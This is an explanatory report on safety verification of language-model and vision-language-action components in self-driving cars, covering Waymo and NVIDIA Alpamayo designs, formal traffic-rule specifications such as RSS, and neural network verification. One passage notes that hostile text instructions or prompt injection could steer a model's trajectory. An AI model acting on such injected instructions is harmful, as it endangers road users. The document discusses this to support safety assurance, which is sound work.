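# Safety verification of language-model components in self-driving cars: what proofs, monitors, tests and road data can show

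## Where language models sit in a driving system

A self-driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, brakes and accelerates a car in place of a human driver. Some of these systems now contain a language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue a sequence of words, or a vision-language model, which also takes in images. Developers want these models to handle rare scenes that ordinary driving data hardly covers. NVIDIA, a chip company whose open driving models many researchers study, gives construction zones, half-hidden pedestrians and unusual right-of-way situations as examples.

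A language-model component is a large language model, or a model built on one, whose output influences how the car drives. Its position in the driving software largely determines how much harm its mistakes can do and which methods could rule them out.

### The driving chain

A traditional driving system is a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data. Perception turns the data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and locates lanes and traffic lights. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. Planning selects a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and then a trajectory. The trajectory is the planned positions and speeds of the ego vehicle (the car that the system drives) over the next few seconds. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. The chain repeats many times a second.

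Engineers can inspect each hand-over in a chain of perception, prediction and planning modules. If the car hits a cyclist, they can use the logs to check whether perception missed the cyclist, prediction got the cyclist's path wrong, or planning left too little room. But a mistake in one module affects the later ones, since the planner cannot yield to a cyclist that perception missed. *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) traces the field's move from modules to end-to-end systems, which learn the whole process from sensor data to driving decision, and then to vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA takes camera images and text and outputs a driving action or path, often with a written explanation.

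Every driving system is designed for a limited set of roads, weather, speeds and times of day, called its operational design domain (ODD). A robotaxi's ODD might be the mapped streets of one city, below 100 km/h, without snow. Safety claims hold only inside the ODD, and a neural network does not automatically detect when the car has left it. The network will produce a path for a snow-covered road just as it does for a dry one, so another part of the system has to detect that the car is outside its ODD.

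### Four places for the model

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, sorts the automotive uses of language models by task, from voice recognition to real-time control. For a safety argument, it is more useful to sort them by where their output enters the driving chain.

| Place | What a wrong output can do | What can still stop it |
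|---|---|---|
| Cabin assistant, outside the driving loop | Mislead or distract a passenger | Separation: no output reaches the planner |
| Slow adviser to a fast planner | Tilt the plan the wrong way, for example towards a closed lane | The fast planner's own object detection; a check on the final path |
| Manoeuvre chooser | Commit the car to a bad decision, such as a lane change with no gap | A planner that finds no safe path for the manoeuvre and declines it; a check on the final path |
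| Path generator (VLA) | Send the car off the road or into another vehicle | Only what comes after the model: a path check, a separate safety system, emergency braking, an attentive driver |

The Ojai, the newest vehicle from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, carries Google's Gemini model as an interactive feature for riders, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). This cabin assistant is not a language-model component by the definition above, because a false answer to a rider doesn't change how the car drives. Voice commands are a borderline case. A request for a warmer cabin doesn't affect the driving, but a request to turn right does once software converts the words into driving commands, as the research system Talk2Drive does.

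Waymo also supplies the main example of the slow adviser. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with two parts that work at different speeds. A "Sensor Fusion Encoder" combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces objects and other features for quick reactions. A "Driving VLM", a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini, handles scenes that are harder to interpret. A diagram in Waymo's 2026 conference slides shows both parts feeding a third, the "world decoder", which outputs driving actions and predictions about other road users. The Driving VLM sends the decoder text and embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that encode what the network has extracted from the scene. "Adviser" is therefore a loose description, because people can't read embeddings as they would a recommendation, and the decoder has learned how much weight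 to give them.

Waymo also lists a safeguard that runs in the car during driving, a validation step. Such a step can reject a path that would hit something the sensors have detected, but it has much less information for catching mistakes about what a scene means. If a police officer waves traffic into the oncoming lane and the vision-language model misreads the gesture, the path straight ahead may be wrong even if it is free of obstacles and passes every geometric test. The same problem arises wherever a language model feeds a conventional planner. Developers added the model to supply an understanding of the scene that the older software lacks, so the older software is poorly equipped to check it.

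The manoeuvre chooser decides what the car should do and leaves the geometry to another module. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, a model with 34 billion parameters, can output such decisions, which NVIDIA calls "meta-actions" (yield, change lanes, stop, accelerate). NVIDIA suggests that a conventional planner could take them as input. On 94,000 internal clips, the company measured the overlap between the model's meta-actions and the correct labels, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The score was about 75 for sideways movement, 74 for lane decisions and 62 for speeding up and slowing down. A mismatch is not necessarily dangerous, since two good drivers may differ on when to slow. But a planner that always followed the meta-actions would often depart from the labels, most often on speed.

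### How Alpamayo produces a path

When the model outputs the path itself, there is no planner between it and the controls. NVIDIA's Alpamayo family is the best documented example. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) writes Alpamayo 1.5 as a function, (c, τ) = f(o, ℓ), where o is what the car has observed so far, ℓ is a text prompt, c is a written explanation of the intended manoeuvre and τ is the trajectory. One query returns both outputs.

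Alpamayo 1.5 has about 10 billion parameters in two parts. The larger part, with 8 billion, is a vision-language model from NVIDIA's Cosmos series. According to NVIDIA's overview of the family, the default input is four frames from each of four cameras, covering 0.4 seconds, plus the car's recent motion and any text instruction. From this, the Cosmos model generates a short explanation, which NVIDIA calls a Chain-of-Causation. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, a typical explanation is that the car is slowing down because of a red light ahead.

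The remaining 2 billion parameters form the "action expert", a diffusion model that turns random noise into a trajectory step by step, guided by the internal state of the Cosmos model. The trajectory has 64 points, one every 0.1 seconds, so it covers the next 6.4 seconds, or about 89 metres at 50 km/h.

Internally the action expert works with an acceleration *a* and a curvature *κ* for each step, and a simple model of motion, the unicycle model, turns these into positions. With speed *v*, heading *θ* and a step of Δt = 0.1 seconds, its simplest form is:

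- new speed = *v* + *a*·Δt
- new heading = *θ* + *κ*·*v*·Δt
- new position = (*x* + *v*·cos *θ*·Δt, *y* + *v*·sin *θ*·Δt)

A path built this way cannot jump sideways, which is why NVIDIA calls the outputs dynamically feasible. A feasible path can still be unsafe. Yu and colleagues show a trajectory that satisfies the equations but turns left into the kerb.

In this design, the action expert takes its guidance from the network's internal state, so nothing in the architecture forces the path to match the explanation. NVIDIA uses reinforcement learning to reward explanations and paths that agree, and reports that this raised consistency by 37% in the first Alpamayo model. The model also samples both its text and its path, so the same images can lead to a different trajectory on a second run unless the engineers fix the random seed, as NVIDIA's example code does.

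The larger Alpamayo models need more memory than the in-car computer has. Alpamayo 2 Super needed up to 72,115 MiB (about 76 GB) in NVIDIA's seven-camera measurement, while the in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor, has 64 GB. NVIDIA therefore treats the large models as teachers. Developers run them in a data centre and train a much smaller model, the student, to imitate their outputs, a process known as distillation. Verification evidence about the teacher does not carry over to the student in the car, because the student is a different network with different weights and makes its own mistakes.

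NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (November 2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model small enough to run in the car. Its language backbone has 2 billion parameters, and it generates an explanation only when the scene requires one. The post's machine-written summary gives the delay from camera image to trajectory as 160 to 190 milliseconds on Thor. A car moving at 50 km/h travels about 2.2 to 2.6 metres in that time.

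### Who runs such models on public roads

Waymo is the clearest case. Its driverless service had reached 14 US cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). An August post by Waymo (2026) still describes the arrangement of fast sensor fusion and a slow vision-language model. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* interprets Waymo's 2025 account as describing the commercial fleet, not a research prototype. If that interpretation is right, a language-model component already influences driverless cars as a slow adviser. The published descriptions of the architecture do not show how much it affects an ordinary mile of driving.

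Public statements conflict on when NVIDIA's Alpamayo models will reach production cars. In January 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would be the first production car to ship with the company's complete driving software, including Alpamayo reasoning, and Electrek reported that the US launch would be in the first quarter. But NVIDIA's own overview, updated in August, gives "around late 2026 or early 2027" as the expected date for the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models. The August statement deserves more weight because it is more specific and appears in a list of common errors about Alpamayo. It does not settle whether any CLA on the road today contains a language-model component. The car's system is "Level 2+", so the human driver has to watch the road throughout and remains the last safeguard.

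Other announcements are about future systems, mostly intended to reach Level 4, at which the system drives inside its ODD with no human ready to take over.

- Bolt, the ride-hailing company, has chosen NVIDIA's Alpamayo software for at least 25,000 Lucid robotaxis in Europe. The project starts with data collection in Madrid in 2027, as reported by Lambert (2026), in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*.
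- Volvo Cars will also adopt the software, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026). The same report from October has Mercedes still waiting for German approval of its city driving assistant, MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO.
- Uber and NVIDIA plan to launch robotaxis in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027, according to NVIDIA (2026).

Tesla and the British company Wayve are harder to classify. Understanding AI describes their driving models as trained end to end, but a model can be trained that way without including a language model. The Chinese companies Li Auto and XPeng market their driver assistance as VLA. If the label is accurate, their models are path generators.

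Companies disagree about how much should depend on one network. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models hallucinate and that competitors take on risk by relying on a single end-to-end system. Thirumalai has a commercial interest in saying so, and if Understanding AI is right that Waymo's own model is also trained end to end, the companies differ mostly in the software around the model. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* describes a conventional safety stack that NVIDIA runs in parallel with the AI driver. When the model generates the car's path, the safety argument depends mostly on that parallel stack.

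### Why older methods fit badly

Conventional automotive software begins with written requirements. An engineer can trace a requirement such as "release the brake only if the pedal is up" to particular lines of code and to a test that exercises them. Neural networks for perception broke this link years ago, but a pedestrian detector at least has one narrow job and an output that a person can mark right or wrong. A vision-language-action model has no line of code for yielding and no separate part responsible for it, so an engineer has nothing inside the model to check a yielding rule against. Yu and colleagues add that the network's internal quantities do not correspond to the terms people use in driving rules, such as lanes, pedestrians and right of way.

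A vision-language-action (VLA) model also accepts language, which adds to the already open-ended range of camera images it can receive. Alpamayo 1.5 lets text steer the trajectory, as NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* explains, so a badly worded or hostile instruction could cause a bad path. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a VLA inherits the known weaknesses of its language backbone, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the model's input. Testers cannot list every sentence and scene that such a model might receive.

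Control software must meet fixed deadlines, but a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a longer explanation takes longer to arrive. Feakins and colleagues found that some general-purpose models answered driving commands in under 0.1 seconds while others took many seconds. Alpamayo 2 Edge saves time by skipping the explanation in routine driving, so its slowest responses presumably come in unusual scenes, where delay is most dangerous. A safety engineer therefore needs to know the worst-case response time, not just the average, and needs a rule for what the car does when an answer comes late.

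Safety standards for machine learning assume that the manufacturer can account for a model's data and development from the start. Feakins and colleagues call a general-purpose model "upstream" when the company that deploys it had no say over its data or training. A carmaker that uses such a model has to assure its safety in a specific vehicle, even though another firm built it for general use. Open weights only partly solve this problem. Anyone may download and fine-tune Alpamayo 2 Super, but NVIDIA keeps private the roughly 115,000 hours of video used to train it. A carmaker who wants to know whether the training data included level crossings in fog has to ask NVIDIA or test the model.

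Last, these models can fail without any fault in the hardware or software. Older safety engineering concentrates on faults, such as a snapped wire, a corrupted memory cell or a programming error. A VLA can output a wrong path even when its hardware works and its software runs as intended, because its training did not prepare it for the scene. Yu and colleagues judged a third of the Alpamayo 1.5 explanations in their benchmark unreliable, though no component had broken in any of those cases. The industry uses the term safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) for the wider topic of hazards that arise although no part has failed. Redundancy, the classic remedy for faults, helps little here because two copies of the same network tend to make the same mistake.

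### Verification, validation and certification

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Validation checks whether a system that meets its specification is right for its purpose. If the rule is "always stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead", verification would show that the car obeys it, while validation would show that 20 metres is too little on a motorway and needlessly long in a traffic jam. Verification is often the harder task for language-model components, because nobody has yet written rules for much of what they do, such as reading a police officer's gesture.

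Certification is a formal statement by an authority or accredited body that a product meets a given standard or regulation, and it covers only what the certificate names. The Decoder's *Nvidia wants to swap robotics data problem for a compute problem* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's safety software, Halos OS, builds on an operating system certified to ASIL D, the strictest of the four integrity levels in the automotive standard for faults. A driving model that runs on this operating system gains a dependable platform but no certification of its own. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B*, the data sheet for the first model in the Alpamayo family, calls for repeated testing and validation of single units and the whole system before any deployment.

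People who call a driving system "verified" or "proven safe" may mean any of three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence. A car following a lorry can illustrate them.

A model meets a property if its output satisfies a stated condition for every input in a defined set. For example, the condition might be that the output path contains no acceleration whenever the camera image shows a vehicle close ahead. Because the network is a mathematical function, a proof could in principle settle whether it meets the property. The proof would not cover a dirty lens, or a lorry painted so oddly that its image falls outside the defined set.

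**The car avoids a class of collision.** The claim is that, inside the ODD, the ego vehicle never runs into the back of a vehicle that brakes no harder than a stated limit. This depends on the sensors, delays, tyres and brakes, and on an assumption about the other driver. The claim can be true even if the language model is unreliable, as long as a downstream component catches every bad path in time, and it can be false even if the model has the property above, for example because the brakes respond late.

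**The fleet's accident rate is acceptable.** This statistical claim means that, over many miles, the cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than a chosen benchmark, usually human drivers on the same roads. It can be true despite individual failures. A fleet that never hits a lorry from behind could still have a poor record at junctions.

The strongest public evidence is Waymo's crash record. Waymo reports more than 170 million miles without a human driver through December 2025, with 82 to 92 percent fewer crashes than average human drivers in three categories of serious crash. These figures measure the whole car, including its lidar, its checks and its choice of streets, so they do not show how much the Driving VLM contributes. In principle, Waymo could replace it with a worse model and see the same crash rates for a long while if the downstream software caught the errors.

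## Turning safe driving into rules a machine can check

To prove that a car avoids a class of collision, engineers first have to specify unambiguously what the car must do. Traffic law is the natural starting point, but legislators wrote it for people, who already have a sense of what counts as a reasonable distance or a good reason to brake. A program can only check conditions it can compute from quantities such as positions and speeds.

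### From legal text to formula

Section 4 of the German road traffic regulations (StVO) requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. Researchers who turn such a sentence into logic usually work in stages. They extract the rule, settle on a concrete reading, define predicates and combine these into a formula. A predicate is a statement about the traffic situation that is true or false at each moment, such as "the lorry is ahead of the ego vehicle". Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, describe a system that checks a language model's manoeuvres before the car carries them out. They take the safe-distance rule through these stages:

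| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Legal text | Keep enough distance to stop safely if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly |
| Concrete reading | The gap must exceed a distance computed from both speeds, both braking limits and the ego vehicle's reaction time |
| Predicates | precedes(lead, ego) and keeps_safe_distance(ego, lead) |
| Formula | G(precedes(lead, ego) → keeps_safe_distance(ego, lead)) |

The arrow means "if ... then". G is the "always" operator of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and it requires the condition to hold at every moment. F, "eventually", requires the condition to hold at some moment. The two can be nested. Lin and colleagues write the action "stop" as FG(in_standstill), which means that the car eventually comes to rest, with a speed within 0.1 m/s of zero, and stays at rest from then on. Metric temporal logic and signal temporal logic (STL)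 add time limits, so G[0,3] requires the condition to hold throughout the next three seconds, and F[0,3] requires it to hold at some moment within them.

If the formula used F instead of G, a car could tailgate for an hour, drop back once and still satisfy the safe-distance rule. The formula is stricter than the German law, which requires the distance only "generally". If another car cuts in, the self-driving car violates the formula at once, even though it has done nothing wrong. Lin and colleagues leave cut-ins out of their printed formula for simplicity.

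In SanDRA's formulas, "always" means only throughout a short planning horizon, 2.5 seconds in one example. After that, SanDRA relies on a fail-safe trajectory, a precomputed path that brings the car to a state where it stays safe.

A true-or-false verdict treats a gap that is 10 centimetres too short like one that is 10 metres too short. Many temporal logics can therefore also give a number, called robustness, which is positive if the car keeps the rule, negative if it breaks it, and larger in size the clearer the case. For the safe-distance predicate, the number can be the actual gap minus the required one. "Always" takes the lowest value over the period, and "eventually" takes the highest. If a car needs 16 metres and its gap shrinks from 25 metres to 12, the robustness of "always keep a safe distance" is −4 metres. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction,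 and Planning* (2025), a survey, counts this as an advantage of temporal logic, and a planner can use the number to prefer the path that breaks a rule least. But the logic does not determine whether driving 4 metres too close is worse than driving 4 km/h too fast, so comparing different rules requires a separate decision.

### The safe distance in numbers

To make "far enough" concrete, Lin and colleagues compare the distances in which the two cars can stop:

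d = v²/(2a) − v_lead²/(2a_lead) + v·t

Here *v* is the ego vehicle's speed, *a* its strongest braking and *t* its reaction time, while *v_lead* and *a_lead* are the speed and strongest braking of the car ahead. The first term is the ego vehicle's braking distance. The second is the distance the lead car covers while it brakes, which reduces the gap the ego vehicle needs. The third is the distance the ego vehicle covers before its brakes act.

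Lin and colleagues set the ego vehicle's braking at 6 m/s² and its reaction time at 0.4 seconds. If both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the lead car can brake at 8 m/s², the required distance is 33.3 − 25 + 8 = 16.3 metres. If the lead car can brake at 10 m/s², the required distance rises to 33.3 − 20 + 8 = 21.3 metres.

Any proof that uses the formula depends on its assumption about how hard the lead car can brake. If the lead car brakes at 10 m/s², harder than assumed, an ego vehicle following exactly 16.3 metres behind will hit it at about 28 km/h, even though the ego vehicle obeyed its rule throughout and the mathematics is correct.

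The other inputs matter as much. A reaction time of one second increases the required gap from 16.3 metres to 28.3, so a slow language model in the control loop lengthens it. If rain cuts the self-driving car's braking to 4 m/s² while a lead car with better tyres still manages 8 m/s², the required gap roughly doubles, from 16.3 metres to 33.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of formal driving rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They begin by conceding that no car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars around it all close in. RSS therefore aims for something weaker: the car should never cause a crash, and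 it should be careful enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present this as a mathematical reading of the legal duty of care, and they build it on five informal rules:

- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

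Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains how these become mathematics. For each driving scenario, RSS pairs a condition that the car can check now with a "proper response", a way of driving that avoids a collision if it begins while the condition holds. When one car follows another, the condition is a minimum distance:

d = v·t + ½·a_acc·t² + (v + a_acc·t)²/(2a) − v_lead²/(2a_lead)

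The new quantity *a_acc* is the strongest acceleration the ego vehicle might apply before it reacts, and *a* now stands for comfortable braking. The proper response is to brake at rate *a* after the reaction time. With the example values Hasuo cites (a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and lead-car braking of 8 m/s²), the distance at 20 m/s is 34.1 metres. That is about twice the German result above, almost entirely because the ego vehicle brakes more gently.

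The proof uses the worst case the model allows, in which the lead car brakes at its limit while the ego vehicle accelerates until it reacts. Under the model's assumption that the lead car can brake harder than the ego vehicle, the gap is smallest either at the start or once the ego vehicle has stopped, so checking those two moments is enough. If the ego vehicle could brake harder, the gap might be smallest while both cars were still moving.

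Induction then extends the result to a whole drive. The car starts in a safe situation. Whenever the gap becomes too short, the car responds properly, and no collision happens before the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The same argument then applies the next time the gap becomes too short. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in KeYmaera X, software that checks proofs about moving systems, and proves that no collision occurs in the longitudinal direction (along the road).

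The theorem's value on a real road depends first on its parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the lead car brakes harder than assumed. Raising the assumed limit makes such failures rarer but makes the car drive more cautiously. With no limit, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary, and with Hasuo's values the required following distance at 20 m/s grows to 59 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say regulators should choose reasonable values. A value set by a regulator would help decide who is to blame for a crash but would not prevent it.

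Coverage is a harder problem because, as Hasuo points out, every scenario needs its own rule and proof, and the number of scenarios is huge. Hasuo argues that even an incomplete list of rules is useful if a simple supervisor applies it. The complex driving software stays in charge while an RSS condition holds, and a simpler controller takes over when the condition is about to fail. In scenarios that no rule covers, the complex software drives without this safeguard, so if it is a vision-language-action model, the car depends on the unverified output of a neural network.

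Hasuo accepts that RSS can sacrifice comfort and progress, and describes extensions that permit shorter gaps, for example by letting the car swerve as well as brake. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS is written as equations of motion rather than statements in logic, so nobody can derive what its rules jointly imply. The paper therefore restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions.

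In Hasuo's account, a vehicle that follows the five principles of RSS is not responsible for an accident, and such a clear boundary would reduce manufacturers' legal risk. Mobileye has a commercial interest in that boundary, but passengers may care more about whether the crash happens.

### What the formulas leave out

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS so that its demands would not contradict each other, a property that traffic codes were not designed to have. Each nearby car sets an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and the ego vehicle obeys the lowest limit. They note that adding a rule to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind would allow contradictions, because the car ahead might be braking at the same time.

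Lin and colleagues describe a recorded scene from a German city in which two traffic rules conflict. The self-driving car approaches a junction with traffic lights at 7.7 m/s (28 km/h), already slowing at 2.1 m/s². The researchers had told the language model to "drive faster". Its first two suggestions, both moves into the right-hand lane, left no collision-free path given the predicted movements of the other cars. The third, to slow down and stay in lane, passed the collision check but failed once the researchers added rules to keep a safe distance, not brake abruptly without reason, and obey the speed limit. The car was going too fast to brake smoothly and still avoid a collision if the car ahead braked suddenly, so it could keep the distance rule only by breaking the rule on abrupt braking. With no permitted action left, the system used its fail-safe trajectory to stop the car.

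That solution depends on how the researchers interpret "without reason". In their formula, abrupt braking is justified when the car is executing a fail-safe action, so the emergency stop satisfies the rule by definition. This definition is practical, but much narrower than what a court would mean by a reason. It is also partly circular, because anything that triggers the fallback becomes a justification. If the perception software reports a pedestrian who does not exist and the fallback brakes hard, the car has not violated the formula, though the driver behind might think it braked without reason.

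Legal drafters often leave such terms open on purpose so that courts can adapt them to circumstances, as Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) note in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*. They studied rules that German courts have derived from one road marking, the solid white line. Some of these rules contain a number, such as the ban on stopping where less than 3 metres remain between the vehicle and the line. Another permits crossing the line "only in exceptional cases", which no formula can list in advance.

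A good driver sometimes has to break a rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, accept that safety-critical situations may justify temporarily breaking the rules and that future systems need a way to allow this. Earlier work had also shown many human drivers breaking the formalised rules in ordinary driving, so Lin and colleagues left those rules out of one test on recorded traffic.

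The usual remedy is to rank the rules. The 2025 survey describes methods that relax lower-priority rules when not all of them can hold. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), the planner chooses the path that least violates the most important rule and considers the next rule only to break a tie. Such a ranking would let the car cross the line to avoid a collision. But if "stay off the solid line" ranks above "do not block traffic", the car would have to wait behind the lorry indefinitely rather than cross by a few centimetres. Somebody also has to choose the order, because traffic law rarely supplies one.

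Perception errors cause a different problem, because the predicates describe the software's estimate of the road. The safe-distance formula applies only if a vehicle precedes the ego vehicle. If the cameras miss a lorry ahead, "precedes" is false and the rule counts as satisfied, however close the car gets. Researchers who formalise traffic rules often assume that perception is correct. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024), for example, explicitly takes correct object detection and a high-definition map as given. Hasuo mentions attempts to make RSS tolerate measurement errors, but a wider margin helps only if the sensors have detected the object.

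Finally, a specification covers only the hazards that someone thought of. Rules about distances and speeds contain nothing about a flooded underpass or a mattress sliding off a roof rack. Both SanDRA and RSS treat a stationary car as safe, which is reasonable if the danger is hitting something, but even this fallback can be a hazard. Jian and colleagues cite a report of a Waymo robotaxi that stopped illegally, blocked the road and hindered emergency crews, which a car can do without breaking any rule about collisions.

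### Letting a language model write the rules

Formalising traffic law by hand is slow, and experts have to repeat the work for each country and each amendment. Several groups have therefore tried using language models to translate the law into rules a machine can check.

Manas and colleagues created an early benchmark of 50 rules, taken mostly from the StVO and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. GPT-4 translated 72.9 percent of them correctly into metric temporal logic when it worked step by step, and 43.8 percent when it did not. The researchers took the most common answer from five runs and checked the translations by hand. Most errors were in the logical connectives. For example, a rule that applies "at roundabouts and crossroads" needs an "or", since no car is at both at once. The researchers had first replaced some vague phrases with concrete ones, such as "under control" with a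 speed below a set maximum, which made the task easier than translating real law.

Zin and colleagues kept the vague wording of the 20 court-derived rules on the solid white line and asked GPT-4.1 to translate them into Prolog, a logic programming language. Human experts judged every output. They found 15 correct translations (75 percent) when the prompt made the model describe the road scene before writing any code, and 12 and 11 with two simpler prompts. The model tended to copy vague terms unchanged, writing a predicate for "safe distance" without a number. It also handled time badly, partly because Prolog has no built-in temporal operators. For example, it tended to translate "Stop until the light turns green" as a prohibition with no end. Both studies used old models, so their percentages probably understate what current models can do.

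Jian and colleagues had the model produce short written requirements from Chinese law, rather than formulas. They scored these by word overlap with a human-written benchmark, where 1 is a perfect match. The model scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, compared with 0.23 and 0.15 without help. Word overlap is a weak test of legal meaning, because requirements as different as "yield to traffic from the left" and "yield to traffic from the right" share all but one of their words.

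Ye and Yin (2026) report the highest figures in *Feedback Makes Perfect*. They had models translate 500 requirements into STL, and the best models got about 89 percent right at the first attempt. The requirements covered driver assistance, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes, not traffic law. Ye and Yin argue that a better translator alone would not eliminate the remaining errors, because people leave out information they would supply if asked. In their method, software restates each formula in plain words, and the user either accepts it or explains what is wrong so that the model can try again, up to ten times. One correction changed "eventually" to "always" in a formula for a window blind that had to stay closed for five minutes. The first version would have been satisfied if the blind was closed at any moment in that period.

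With this loop, the four strongest models reached 98.0 to 99.2 percent. Another language model played the user in those runs, so Ye and Yin also had experts audit 634 accepted formulas, and the experts found 629 correct. Ye and Yin stress that a user's acceptance does not prove the formula matches what the user meant. At the audit's error rate, a rule book of 310 provisions, the size of Jian and colleagues' collection, would contain two or three wrong formulas that had passed review. The error rate would probably be higher for traffic law because of its exceptions and cross-references.

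Having people read the formulas is a poor way to catch mistakes in them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) asked 62 people, some of them trained in formal methods, whether sets of STL constraints would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a simple capture-the-flag game. They were right 45 percent of the time on average, and did especially badly on faulty specifications because they tended to approve what they were shown. The game is very different from road traffic, but specialists formalising driving situations have had similar trouble. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which expresses a standard's list of dangerous driving situations in STL, describes how a debugging tool revealed gaps between its formulas and their intended meaning.

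*TR2MTL* includes an example in which the formula is weaker than the traffic rule it is meant to express. The rule requires a driver to signal for *t* seconds before overtaking. The formula, which Manas and colleagues give the model as a pattern to follow, uses an operator that they define as true if the condition held at some past moment in the interval, so a single flash of the indicator satisfies the formula.

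Reviewers also have to check the rules against each other. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) calls efficiently establishing the consistency of STL requirements an important open problem. A set of requirements is consistent if some behaviour could satisfy them all. Zin and colleagues found that the model captured many exceptions within single rules but did not reliably determine which of two conflicting rules takes precedence.

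*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) concludes that formulas written by a language model need formal validation before anyone relies on them. If so, the main benefit of using a language model to translate driving rules into formulas, rather than to drive, is that people can feasibly check its output. A translator produces a few hundred formulas before any car uses them, whereas a driving model produces new outputs several times a second in scenes that nobody has reviewed. Experts can have each formula restated in words and run it on drives whose legality they already know, as Manas and colleagues did with simulated lawful and unlawful trajectories.

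Even imperfect translations can find real faults. Jian and colleagues built a compliance monitor from the requirements they had derived and used it on 20 driving systems at a Chinese competition, with virtual traffic added to real roads. It recorded 85 percent of the systems illegally crossing lane markings and more than half failing to yield properly. Experts checked the results and found them accurate. The organisers had designed the scenes to provoke violations, so these rates don't represent everyday driving.

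A mistake in the formula matters more when the formula is the property to be proved. The same wrong rule then goes into every car in the fleet, and a verifier can correctly prove that the cars obey it. If the same language model both drives the car and translates the law, it may misread a rule the same way in both tasks, and the check would miss the error.

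## Proving properties of the neural network itself

Suppose the rule is right, and engineers want to know whether the network obeys it. Tests cover only the inputs somebody tried. Neural network verification is the search for proofs that cover every input in a defined set. For a network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a property *ψ*, it asks:

for every *x* in *X*, does *ψ*(*f*(*x*)) hold?

Verifiers, the programs that look for these proofs, usually search for a counterexample, which is an input in *X* whose output breaks the property (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). Finding one counterexample disproves the property, and showing that none exists proves it.

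Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. A network is locally robust at an image it labels correctly, such as a picture of a stop sign, if the label stays the same whenever each pixel value changes by at most a small amount ε. Testing cannot prove this even for tiny images, because there are too many variations to try. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, there are about 10^1,465 images to test.

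### From intervals to branch-and-bound

A simple neural network alternates linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. An activation function then changes each sum. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Interval bound propagation, the verification method that needs the least computation, replaces every number in this calculation with a range. If an input lies between *l* and *u*, a positive weight *w* gives the range from *wl* to *wu*, and a negative weight swaps the two ends. The verifier adds the lower ends to get a lower bound for the sum, adds the upper ends to get an upper bound, and passes the result to the next layer.

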